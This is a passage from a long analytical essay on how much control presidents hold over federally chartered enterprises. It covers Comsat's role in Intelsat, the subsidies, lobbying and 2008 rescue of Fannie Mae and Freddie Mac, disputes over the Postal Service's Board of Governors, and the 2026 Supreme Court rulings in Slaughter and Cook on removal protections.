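Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, for a total of 72.6 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 percent, so even with all three on its side the United States had only 68.6 percent and needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent, exactly the share those three countries held. European members could therefore delay a contract for two months,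 but they could block it permanently only if Canada, Japan or Australia joined them.

The remaining members together had 39.9 percent and could not pass anything without the United States. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, reducing everyone else's share in proportion, but Forethought says the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. That minimum fits better with Levin's figure of 61 percent for the starting share. The example vote has the same result with either starting share.

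In practice Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. Its satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

### How Comsat lost its role

In return for such favorable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much of the system the United States used, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. They also made it easier for groups of countries to set up regional systems.

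Comsat's charter could not protect its position as Intelsat's manager. The 1962 Act authorized Comsat to manage a satellite system, but its role in Intelsat came from an agreement that other governments would not renew on the same terms. The treaty also reduced what the American government could achieve through Comsat. Before 1973, a president who persuaded the whole Comsat board to back a proposal could count on a majority in Intelsat, but afterward he also needed foreign votes.

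The compromise over ownership did not last either. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-3* changed the rules for electing Comsat's board in 1969 but kept the president's three directors. In 1972 the FCC opened the domestic satellite market to competing companies and set conditions on how AT&T and Comsat could enter it. AT&T sold its Comsat shares the next year but remained an important customer, so it kept much of the influence that Levin had worried about.

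Intelsat competed with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition on the busy routes between rich countries forced it to lower its prices. Its rules against price discrimination required it to lower them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to support a network that existed partly to win friends in developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

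The aerospace company Lockheed Martin bought 49 percent of Comsat in 1999 but could not buy the rest while the 1962 limits on shareholding remained in force. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the sections on Comsat's board and financing ceased to be effective on March 17, 2000. Lockheed completed the purchase that August.

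## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) that buy home loans from banks. Their implied federal backing let them raise money much more easily than Comsat, which had to convince investors that satellites would be profitable. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and covered their losses. As of late 2026, it still controls them.

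### How Fannie Mae left the budget

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a government-owned subsidiary of the RFC. It bought mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration so that lenders had cash for new loans. In 1954 Congress turned it into a mixed-ownership corporation whose shareholders were the government and the lenders that sold it mortgages. The Heritage Foundation's *Fannie and Freddie* quotes President Eisenhower as wanting private capital to build up and "speed retirement of the government's investment".

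In 1968 Congress split Fannie Mae in two. One part, Ginnie Mae, stayed in the government, and the other kept the old name and became a company owned entirely by private shareholders. Congress acted then mainly because of the federal budget. In 1967 the President's Commission on Budget Concepts had recommended a single budget that covered almost all government activity but excluded government-sponsored enterprises that were entirely privately owned. Under that budget, a government-owned Fannie Mae would have added to the deficit whenever it borrowed to buy mortgages, and the Vietnam War was already straining the budget. Selling the shares took Fannie Mae's debt off the government's books and let it borrow just as much without adding to the deficit, but taxpayers were still likely to pay if it failed.

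Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970 to buy mortgages from thrifts, the savings institutions that made most home loans. According to a Federal Housing Finance Agency timeline, it belonged to the Federal Home Loan Bank System until 1989, when it too became a shareholder-owned company. Freddie Mac mostly bundled mortgages into pools and sold investors a share of the payments. It guaranteed these mortgage-backed securities against default for a fee.

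At first, Fannie Mae borrowed money to buy mortgages and kept them. This was risky because a company that borrows for short periods to hold 30-year mortgages loses money when interest rates rise. By 1981, the market value of Fannie Mae's debts exceeded that of its assets by almost $11 billion, but investors kept lending to it at fairly low rates.

### What the implied guarantee was worth

*Assessing the Public Costs and Benefits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Phaup 1996), a Congressional Budget Office study, explains why investors saw little risk in the two companies' securities. The law required both companies to tell investors that the government did not back their securities, but other laws suggested that it did. Each company had a Treasury credit line of more than $2 billion, paid no state or local income tax, and did not have to register its securities with the Securities and Exchange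 Commission. Banks could hold unlimited amounts of these securities, and the government accepted them as collateral for its own deposits. Investors reasonably concluded that the government would not let the companies default.

Crippen (2001), in *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs*, told Congress that the housing government-sponsored enterprises (Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks) could borrow at about 0.41 percentage points less than similar private firms. Together they owed more than $1.6 trillion, so this advantage was worth about $6.6 billion a year. If Fannie Mae borrowed $200,000 to buy a mortgage, it would save $820 a year. CBO estimated that $500 of this (0.25 points) went to the homeowner through a lower mortgage rate and Fannie Mae kept the other $320.

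CBO's own totals also include the companies' guaranteed securities and tax exemptions, and they count the future savings from each year's new borrowing:

| Year | Total subsidy | To mortgage borrowers | Kept by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | To Home Loan Banks' members and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $6.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2000 | $13.6 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
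| 2003 | $23.0 billion | $13.6 billion | $6.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac replied that they received no subsidy because the government never sent them a check. This is a poor argument, since other firms would gladly have paid for the same privileges. Their claim that some of their advantage came from efficiency is more plausible. CBO attributed none of the advantage to efficiency and admitted that this might make its estimate too high, though some of its other assumptions had the opposite effect.

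The borrowers' share is the least certain number. *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* (Lucas and Torregrosa 2004), the source of the 2003 figures, also reports an estimate by Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, that the companies lowered mortgage rates by only 0.07 percentage points. By that estimate, the homeowner in the example would save $140 a year.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac largely decided the size of the subsidy without a vote in Congress, because it grew whenever they borrowed more. They kept about 0.16 points on mortgages they funded with debt but only 0.05 on those they turned into securities for other investors, so they had a good reason to choose debt funding, the riskier business. Between 1990 and 2000, the mortgages Fannie Mae held rose from 28 to 45 percent of its outstanding debt and securities, and Freddie Mac's rose from 6 to 38 percent.

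### How the companies weakened their oversight

In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). The companies paid for it through fees, but unlike the main bank regulators, it could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year. The companies could therefore take their complaints about OFHEO to the legislators who controlled its budget.

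Congress also set low capital requirements in the law. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. The companies needed capital equal to 2.5 percent of their assets plus 0.45 percent of the securities they guaranteed for others. Banks had to hold more than twice as much. OFHEO was supposed to add a requirement based on risk, but Congress specified much of the test, and the office did not issue the rule until 2001.

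Phaup calculated that the subsidy accounted for more than 40 percent of the companies' profits in 1995. Their executives were paid partly in shares, which gave them a strong personal incentive to protect it. Fannie Mae opened 25 local offices, which its general counsel said would give it "25 networks of support", and judged executives partly on how well they had defended its charter. In 1995 the companies defeated a proposed fee on their debt. By Phaup's figures, a fee of 0.2 percentage points would have cost them over $800 million a year. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, found that they spent more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, about a fifth of what that fee would have cost in one year. According to the Senate Budget Committee, they successfully lobbied Congress and several presidents against higher capital requirements.

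The accounting scandals showed how little OFHEO could detect. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had understated its profits by about $5 billion to make its earnings look steady. A new outside auditor found the problem before OFHEO did. OFHEO then examined Fannie Mae more closely and in 2004 reported improper accounting there too. Fannie Mae eventually reduced its previously reported profits by about $6.3 billion. In 1998 it had put off recording about $200 million of expenses, which let it reach the earnings target for its executives' maximum bonuses.

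OFHEO later reported that while it was investigating Fannie Mae, the company's lobbyists had encouraged a congressional request for an inquiry into OFHEO. It said they had also sought a clause in a spending bill to withhold some of the agency's money until it had a new director. OFHEO was not a neutral source, but its account fits what one would expect when a regulator depends on annual appropriations. The campaign failed, and Fannie Mae's chief executive left in December 2004. The companies had not captured OFHEO completely, but they had helped to keep it small and its powers weak.

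There is little sign that the directors appointed by the president restrained Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Presidents appointed five of the eighteen directors at each company, a minority like the one on Comsat's board. These appointees served one-year terms and owed the same duty to shareholders as the other thirteen directors. After the Freddie Mac scandal, OFHEO concluded that their terms were too short for them to play a meaningful role. Presidents often gave the seats to political allies. George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

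### The rescue of 2008

Fannie Mae's assets and guarantees grew from $1.3 trillion in 2000 to $3.1 trillion in 2008. According to the Senate Budget Committee, both companies lowered their lending standards during the housing boom to avoid losing business to rivals. When house prices fell, they had too little capital to cover the losses.

On July 30, 2008, Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The new regulator could spend the companies' fees without an appropriation, and the president could dismiss its single director only for cause. Less than six weeks later, FHFA put both companies into conservatorship, a form of legal control meant to preserve a failing company until it recovers. The agency took over the powers of the companies' shareholders, directors and managers. The Treasury agreed to cover their losses in return for preferred shares that paid a 10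 percent dividend, and for the right to buy 79.9 percent of their common stock.

The Treasury had put over $183 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by the end of 2011, according to the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA-OIG, 2012). FHFA expected the total to reach between $220 billion and $311 billion by 2014, and its acting director doubted that taxpayers would get all their money back. These forecasts were too pessimistic, as the companies became profitable again in 2012 and the total stopped at about $191 billion.

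In August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10 percent dividend with a sweep of nearly all the companies' profits. FHFA argued that the companies could not reliably earn the old dividend of almost $19 billion a year and had been borrowing from the Treasury to pay it. Shareholders complained that the government had changed the terms just as profits were returning. They had a point, though without the rescue their shares would probably have been worthless. By 2019 the companies had paid about $300 billion, none of which reduced what they owed.

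The sweep also stopped them from rebuilding their capital, so they could not safely leave government control. The Treasury has since let them keep their profits, but its claim on them grows by the same amount.

The rescue brought back the accounting question of 1968. The Heritage Foundation's *Revealing Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's Budget Costs* explains that CBO now treats the companies very differently from the White House budget office, which leaves them out of the budget as private firms under temporary control. That control has lasted 18 years.

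### Whether private lenders did worse

Defenders of the two companies point out that lenders without federal charters made worse loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 percent of those whose loans Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on their payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those whose loans private firms had turned into securities. The loans differed in other ways, such as the size of the down payment, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It counts against the view that the implied guarantee alone caused the crisis, since firms without one took bigger risks.

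The crisis also weakened Phaup's case for privatization. He had argued in 1996 that private firms could by then connect home buyers with investors without a subsidy. But in 2007 investors stopped buying most new private mortgage securities, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying loans.

But better loans did not save the companies. At the end of 2007 their assets and guarantees were about 75 times their capital, so a loss of little more than 1 percent would have wiped that capital out. Lenders would not have let an ordinary company operate with so little. The comparison therefore supports the companies' lending standards but not their charters. Michel (2026), a critic at the Cato Institute, told a House hearing that it was "unfathomable" to consider keeping them after 2008. That goes too far, because a government could keep the companies but charge openly for the guarantee and require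 much more capital.

### *Collins v. Yellen* and the two boards

Shareholders sued over the profit sweep, arguing that FHFA had exceeded its powers and that its director's protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the first claim because the 2008 law bars courts from interfering with a conservator acting within its powers, and the sweep was within them. The shareholders won the second claim, seven to two. The Court had ruled a year earlier that Congress could not protect the single head of the consumer finance agency from dismissal, and it applied the same reasoning to FHFA, even though FHFA was a smaller agency and its "for cause" standard gave the director fairly weak protection.

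The shareholders got little from their victory. The Court did not cancel the sweep, because the acting director who agreed to it had never been protected from dismissal. President Biden gained more, since he used the ruling to dismiss FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, the same day.

The FHFA, the regulator in *Collins*, also controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In March 2025, within days of taking office as Donald Trump's FHFA director, Bill Pulte removed 14 of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards, while his agency continued to supervise the companies. Unlike Trump at the TVA, Pulte could choose new directors without waiting for the Senate.

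In January 2026 Trump ordered the purchase of $200 billion in mortgage bonds to lower mortgage rates, and Pulte said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy them. The purchase did not require congressional approval. In 2008 Congress had tried to fix the old regulator's weakness by giving its replacement, FHFA, its own income and a director protected from removal at will. After *Collins*, FHFA still had its own income, but the president could direct how it used its power over the companies.

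### The stalled share sale

Trump has said since 2025 that he wants to sell shares in the companies to the public while keeping the government's implicit guarantee. In June 2026 he said a sale was still under consideration, as Wolak reported in *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table* (2026). He put the companies' combined value at $1 trillion, but an analyst quoted in The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026) thought $200 billion to $250 billion was fair. Trump had also just chosen Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, and analysts expected the second job to delay a sale further, according to Martinez's *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (2026).

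In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined the government would deal with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after", according to *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026). Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* that the push had fallen apart by mid-November.

The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who has a large stake in both companies, wants the conservatorships to end by the end of 2027. He warns that Democrats could otherwise "weaponize" the companies (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). A share sale alone would not remove that risk, because the president could still dismiss the companies' regulator at will.

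## The Postal Service and its Board of Governors

The Postal Reorganization Act of 1970 put the Postal Service under nine part-time governors, who choose the postmaster general. The president may remove the governors "only for cause", a protection Congress never clearly gave the TVA's directors. The Postal Service is legally an "independent establishment" rather than a corporation, but in practice it works much like one and covers most of its costs with its own revenue.

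### Why Congress gave up the Post Office

Before 1971 the Post Office was a cabinet department, and the postmaster general was often the president's campaign manager. Under Franklin Roosevelt, James Farley ran both the Democratic Party and the Post Office. Members of Congress helped choose local postmasters, who were usually party supporters. Congress, rather than the postmaster general, also set postage rates and wages. Wages were the department's biggest cost, and the Treasury covered its losses.

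In October 1966 the Chicago post office, the largest in the world, came to a standstill with a backlog of about 10 million pieces of mail. President Johnson appointed a commission under Frederick Kappel, a former chairman of AT&T. In 1968 the commission recommended a government-owned corporation that would cover its own costs. Later bills replaced the proposed corporation with an independent agency but kept the aim of self-sufficiency, as Wald (1993) recounts in the appeals court opinion *Mail Order Association of America v. United States Postal Service*.

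The unions had influence in Congress and were wary of losing it, and the reorganization bill moved slowly. In March 1970, letter carriers in New York City walked out over pay. A carrier started at about $6,200 a year and needed 21 years to reach the top rate of about $8,400. Some 200,000 workers joined the illegal strike, and President Nixon sent troops to sort the mail. The settlement gave postal workers a 6 percent raise immediately and promised another 8 percent once Congress passed a reorganization. The Act also let the unions bargain over wages, with binding arbitration instead of a right to strike. Most of the design came from Kappel's commission, but Congress might well not have adopted it without the strike.

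### The governors and the rate commission

The House committee that worked on the bill thought a postmaster general who served at the president's pleasure would find it "nearly impossible to disassociate himself" from the president's political obligations. It doubted that a fixed term would help, because he would probably still leave when the president wanted him to. It therefore put a board between them. The president appoints the governors with the Senate's consent, and only the governors can hire or dismiss the postmaster general. He and his deputy also sit on the board, bringing it to eleven members. One congressman feared that this arrangement would make the postmaster general an "absolute czar" whom neither voters nor their representatives could reach.

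No more than five of the nine governors may belong to the same party. At first they served nine-year terms, with one ending each year, so a president could expect to fill four seats in a four-year term, one short of a majority. In a little-noticed change in 2006, Congress cut the terms to seven years, which raised the expected number to about five and gave a one-term president a fair chance of appointing a majority.

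The Act also created a second independent body, the Postal Rate Commission, with five members. To raise postal rates, the governors had to ask the commission, which held hearings and recommended rates. The governors could accept the recommendation, send it back, or let it take effect "under protest" and challenge it in court. They could change the rates themselves only after the commission had considered the matter twice, and only if every governor agreed in writing. These limits were much stricter than any the TVA's board faced when it set electricity rates.

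Congress has changed several parts of this design:

| Subject | 1970 Act | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Governors' terms | Nine years | Seven years, two terms at most (2006) |
| Qualifications | Represent the public interest | At least four governors must have managed organizations with 50,000 or more employees (2006) |
| Prices | Commission recommends, governors decide | Renamed Postal Regulatory Commission enforces an inflation-based cap on most mail (2006) |
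| Retirees' health care | No advance payments | Large advance payments (2006), repealed (2022) |
| Inspector general | None | Governors appoint (1996), then governors and regulator jointly (2022) |

The law now protects inspectors general from removal more strongly than it protects governors. Under the U.S. Code, removing an inspector general requires cause and the written agreement of at least seven governors and three members of the regulatory commission. In January 2025 the Postal Service had only six governors, too few to use that procedure.

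The self-financing rule has held up less well. Congress phased out the general subsidy but kept giving orders. For decades it used a clause in its annual spending bills to require six-day delivery, and in 2013 the Postal Service had to abandon a plan to stop delivering letters on Saturdays. The 2006 law made the Postal Service pay about $5.5 billion a year in advance for retirees' health care, just as people were sending fewer letters. It stopped paying in 2012, and the 2022 law canceled about $57 billion in missed payments. In fiscal 2026 the Postal Service took in $82.9 billion and still lost $6.5 billion. An enterprise that loses money year after year will eventually need help from Congress, so the Postal Service's financial independence depends on sales that the governors can do little to revive.

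### Bush's order to the governors

The clearest test of the governors' protection began when the commission recommended a 29-cent stamp instead of the 30-cent stamp they wanted. In January 1991 the governors let the new rates take effect and decided to challenge one part of the commission's decision in court. They estimated that the new rates brought in an extra $20 million a day.

The Justice Department, which normally represents federal agencies, refused to bring the case or to let the Postal Service's own lawyers bring it. It argued that a suit between two parts of the executive branch was not a real dispute that a court could decide. The Postal Service filed anyway. On December 11, 1992, about five weeks after he lost the election, President George H. W. Bush ordered the postmaster general and the governors to help withdraw the filings. The board's chairman answered on January 4 that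 most of the governors believed they could continue. Bush replied the same day that he would remove governors "if necessary" to have the filings withdrawn.

Six members of the board sued, including the postmaster general, Marvin Runyon, and his deputy. On January 7, in *Mackie v. Bush*, federal district judge Oberdorfer ordered Bush not to remove them for the time being. He gave a narrow reason in his *Amended Memorandum*. The appeals court was already considering whether the Postal Service could represent itself, and Bush might have ended the case before the court could answer that question if he dismissed the people who had brought it. A short delay would not hurt Bush, but losing most of the board during a change of presidents could disrupt the Postal Service. Oberdorfer admitted that his power to give a president such an order was "not free from doubt".

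The next day Bush tried to change the board's membership without dismissing anyone. One of the six, Crocker Nevin, had finished his term in December and was serving the extra year that the law allows until a successor "has qualified". Bush used his constitutional power to fill vacancies during a Senate recess and gave Nevin's seat to Thomas Ludlow Ashley, a former congressman and an old friend.

On January 15 the appeals court let the governors' brief stand. Wald later explained that the Postal Service must first ask the Justice Department either to represent it or to let it use its own lawyers, but that a refusal could not stop it from exercising a right to sue that Congress had given it. In July, Oberdorfer (1993) ruled in *MacKie v. Clinton* that Ashley's appointment was void because Nevin still held the seat. He dismissed the claim about removal as moot, since Bush had left office on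 January 20 and the governors had won the underlying dispute.

Very little of this survived on appeal. In October 1993 the D.C. Circuit vacated the January injunction as moot in *Mackie v. Clinton*, and in March 1994 it did the same to the July ruling. In 1996 it rejected Oberdorfer's reading of "qualified" in a case about a credit union regulator with a similar clause, and held that the president could dismiss a member of that agency whose term had expired. The credit union law had no express for-cause rule, so a postal governor serving an extra year would have a better argument against dismissal, though it could still fail. Only Wald's opinion remains, and it concerns who may represent the Postal Service in certain rate cases.

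So no court decided whether disobeying a president is "cause". Bush's best argument was that the governors were breaking the law by suing without permission, which would look like misconduct under almost any definition. That argument failed once the appeals court held that they could sue. Their refusal would have been harder to defend if he had ordered them to do something plainly within his authority.

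The clause still helped, because it gave the governors a plausible case and a judge a reason to make Bush wait. They also had the unusual advantages that the job paid only $10,000 a year and that Bush had less than three weeks left in office. A president at the start of his term could have outlasted them.

### Years without governors

The for-cause clause had no effect when the board had no governors to protect. A quorum is six of the board's eleven members, so the postmaster general and the deputy need at least four governors with them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors* (2025) records that the board had no quorum from December 2014 until August 2019. James Bilbray was the only governor for the last year of President Obama's second term. He left in December 2016, and there were no governors until August 2018.

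Obama had nominated governors, but the Senate did not confirm them. Press reports blamed Senator Bernie Sanders for placing "holds", notices that a senator objects to a vote. The R Street Institute (2016), a free-market think tank, noted that Sanders had not publicly confirmed this and that the Senate does not require senators to disclose holds. A hold has no legal force and the majority leader can ignore it, but a senator who wanted different governors could still use holds to leave the Postal Service with none, without giving a reason.

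Just before losing its quorum in 2014, the board delegated its authority to a Temporary Emergency Committee made up of its remaining members. This kept the mail moving. The TVA had no such arrangement when it lost its quorum in 2025. But some powers, including setting prices and hiring the postmaster general, belong to the governors alone. The board's resolution did not require a minimum number of governors to use them, so, as the R Street Institute pointed out, one person might have held them all. After Bilbray left, the only remaining board members were the postmaster general and her deputy, whom the board was supposed to supervise, and nobody held the statutory power to dismiss the postmaster general.

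The vacancies also defeated the purpose of the staggered terms, which the Act's drafters had expected to leave any president with a board appointed mostly by his predecessors. Because the seats were empty when Donald Trump took office in 2017, the board eventually consisted entirely of his appointees.

### Louis DeJoy and President Biden

In May 2020 the governors chose Louis DeJoy, a logistics executive and Republican fundraiser, as postmaster general. He took office on June 15 and soon cut back on late and extra delivery trips. On-time performance fell from 92 percent in May to about 81 percent by August 8, less than three months before an election in which tens of millions of people planned to vote by mail.

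The courts acted before any president could. The Act requires the Postal Service to notify its regulator and let the public comment before it makes changes that affect service nationwide. A federal court in Washington blocked the changes because the Postal Service had skipped these steps, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed a brief in the case. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, reports that judges in four districts issued preliminary injunctions. The duty to consult the regulator gave judges a simple rule to enforce without deciding what DeJoy was trying to do.

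When President Biden took office in January 2021, he could not dismiss DeJoy, and Trump had appointed all six governors then serving. Biden filled the three vacant seats within about five months, but his appointees were still outnumbered six to three. Some Democrats in Congress urged him to remove the whole board for cause, arguing that it had failed to supervise DeJoy. Biden instead waited for terms to end, and by May 2022 he had appointed five of the nine governors. DeJoy kept his job for almost three more years, so at least one of those five evidently did not want to dismiss him.

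The law was meant to make a president wait for governors' terms to end before changing the Postal Service's leadership. This frustrated anyone who thought the 2020 election gave Biden a right to new management, and it would have been intolerable if DeJoy had gone on slowing the mail. But the same rule would protect a postmaster general who refused to slow it. The courts had already dealt with the urgent problem, so waiting did less harm than it might have.

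Biden then lost much of his influence over the board through vacancies. At the end of 2024, four of his nominees were waiting for votes. Senator Rand Paul objected to considering them, arguing that Trump should get to choose, and the nominations lapsed on January 3, 2025. Trump therefore returned to office with three seats empty and a fourth held by a governor whose term had expired.

### Steiner, the mail-ballot order and the new nominees

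In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Trump was preparing an order to dismiss the governors and put the Postal Service under Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. The governors hired outside lawyers and prepared to sue. The White House denied that such an order was coming, but Trump said publicly that he was considering a kind of merger. An executive order could not lawfully have transferred the powers Congress had given the board, and the plan did not go ahead.

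DeJoy resigned in March 2025. In May the governors, most of whom Biden had appointed, named David Steiner to succeed him. Steiner was a former chief executive of Waste Management and sat on the board of FedEx. The letter carriers' union objected that a director of a competitor should not run the Postal Service. Steiner gave up the FedEx seat and started in July.

The next conflict was over voting. In the spring of 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling the Postal Service to make rules for mail ballots. Raw Story's *Trump might be able to attack mail ballots despite Supreme Court order* (2026) describes the order as directing the Postal Service to withhold ballot delivery in states that refused to give the federal government voter information, and reports that, as of June, Steiner was already carrying it out. By law the board, not the president, directs the Postal Service, and in 1992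 most of the governors refused a presidential order about a lawsuit over rates. In 2026 the Postal Service wrote a rule on a much more sensitive subject without Trump having to dismiss anyone first.

Voting groups and states went to court, and the legal position changed several times in a month:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | A federal judge in Massachusetts blocks the Postal Service from carrying out the ballot section of the order |
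| August 21 | The Postal Service's final rule becomes public |
| August 26 | The judge cancels the injunction |
| August 27 | California's new suit against the Postal Service is on file |
| September 3 | An application seeks to suspend a temporary restraining order |

In the *Order Granting PI* (2026), the judge limited the August injunction to elections on or before November 3. She reasoned that fewer than 90 days remained and that millions of people needed to know how they could vote. When the rule appeared anyway, the challengers asked her to enforce the injunction. The Department of Justice replied in its *Federal Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the government had told the court about the rule immediately and that the rule took account of the injunctions then in force. The later dates come from the *Application for a stay of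 the temporary restraining order* (2026). The board had not restrained the Postal Service, so outsiders had to rely on judges to do it, as they had in 2020.

Trump had meanwhile begun to fill the empty seats. According to MoveOn's *Protect our elections*, a petition against the nominees, he named four Republicans a few weeks before the ballot order, three of whom had expressed doubts about the 2020 election result. MoveOn is a campaign group, not a neutral source, but the party count is not in dispute. Heckman and Wagner (2026) reported in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* that the administration had submitted only Republicans by July 23. On July 22, Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, had demanded a freeze on the nominations and warned that the board's independence was at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Warning of Partisan Takeover, Senate Democrat Demands Freeze on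 Trump Postal Board* (2026).

An all-Republican slate does not by itself break the law. The limit of five governors from one party applies to those in office, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the statute sets no order for considering nominees. Derek Kan, the vice chair, is a Republican whom Biden appointed. Robert Duncan, another Republican, cannot stay past December 8, 2026. After Duncan leaves, Kan and four new Republicans would make exactly five, a majority of the nine seats. Trump could then leave the seats reserved for other parties vacant indefinitely, because the party limit does not require a president to nominate anyone from the opposition.

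He may also gain the power to dismiss the remaining governors, if their for-cause clause does not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The Senate was still considering the nominees on November 19 (Kroesen, 2026, *USPS Board Nominations Face Scrutiny as Senate Weighs Lame-Duck Confirmations*). The board needs some of them confirmed soon, because at most four of the six governors who were serving in January 2025 can stay past December 8 without a new appointment. Those four, with Steiner and his deputy, would make exactly the quorum of six. If one more left before the Senate confirmed anybody, an emergency committee would take over again, and Steiner and his deputy would have two of its five votes.

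## Corporate boards after the Supreme Court's removal rulings of 2026

The postal governors' protection from dismissal without cause now depends on how far judges extend two Supreme Court decisions of June 29, 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. *Trump v. Cook* kept it for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Court did not decide in either case whether Congress can protect the directors of a corporation that sells electricity or delivers mail.

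### *Slaughter* and the end of *Humphrey's Executor*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said they did not fit his administration's priorities and cited none of the grounds for removal listed in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, but lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three.

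Chief Justice Roberts reasoned from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The president cannot do this alone, so he needs officers to use his power for him. Roberts argued that voters can hold the president responsible for these officers' work only if he can dismiss them. Since the Constitution does not mention dismissal by the president, Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress. In 1789 the House deleted a clause making the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President", because it might suggest that the power came from Congress, and replaced it with wording that implied the president already had it.

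In *Humphrey's Executor* the Court had protected the FTC's members by calling their work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected those categories and wrote that an agency that "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues them in federal court. Roberts left open the possibility of protection only for agencies that exercise no executive power.

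Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the House in 1789 was debating whether removals required the Senate's consent, not whether Congress could limit the reasons for them. Her argument is stronger here, since no version of the bill dealt with reasons. She also noted that Congress had written for-cause rules for commissions since 1887 and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She objected that in practice a limit on party membership means little if a president can fire everyone from the other party. The FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

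Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power. He wrote that not every office created by Congress comes with "executive or even sovereign power", and gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of bodies with federal charters. He also left open the status of special courts such as the Tax Court. The TVA falls somewhere between the FTC and the Boy Scouts, but he gave little guidance on where.

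### *Cook* and the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who had made himself chairman of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He said she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the board. Less than half an hour later Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he tried to fire her, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

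The government did not challenge the statute that allows Federal Reserve governors to be removed only "for cause". It argued that judges could not review the president's view of what counts as cause, or that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough. The Court rejected both arguments, five to four. Roberts wrote that cause must be substantial, and that it depends partly on how serious the alleged conduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A governor also has a right to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it, and a deadline for doing so. A social media post did not meet this standard. Cook kept her seat for the time being, but Trump could try again if he followed a proper procedure.

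Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors was unconstitutional, and the majority addressed the question to answer him. Roberts relied on the first and second Banks of the United States. Private stockholders chose the directors of the first, which Congress chartered in 1791. At the second, chartered in 1816, the president appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had wanted "a *private* not a *public* Direction" because suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as part of this tradition, though he added that Congress could not necessarily give it regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats this part of the opinion as a holding,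 even though the case was at an early stage. Justices Alito and Barrett objected that the Court should have waited to decide the question.

Thomas's historical objection is hard to answer. The early banks were corporations with "no sovereign power", he wrote, and they did not regulate other banks. The Federal Reserve's board writes rules for banks and can fine them up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power under the *Slaughter* test. Sotomayor joined the majority in *Cook*, but her *Slaughter* dissent asked why monetary policy should be special and how closely an agency must resemble the old banks to qualify. Justice Kavanaugh gave the most practical reason for the result, which was that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could disrupt the world economy. That is a good reason for caution with a central bank, but it doesn't help judges decide a case about the Postal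 Service.

### Whether building, selling or delivering is executive power

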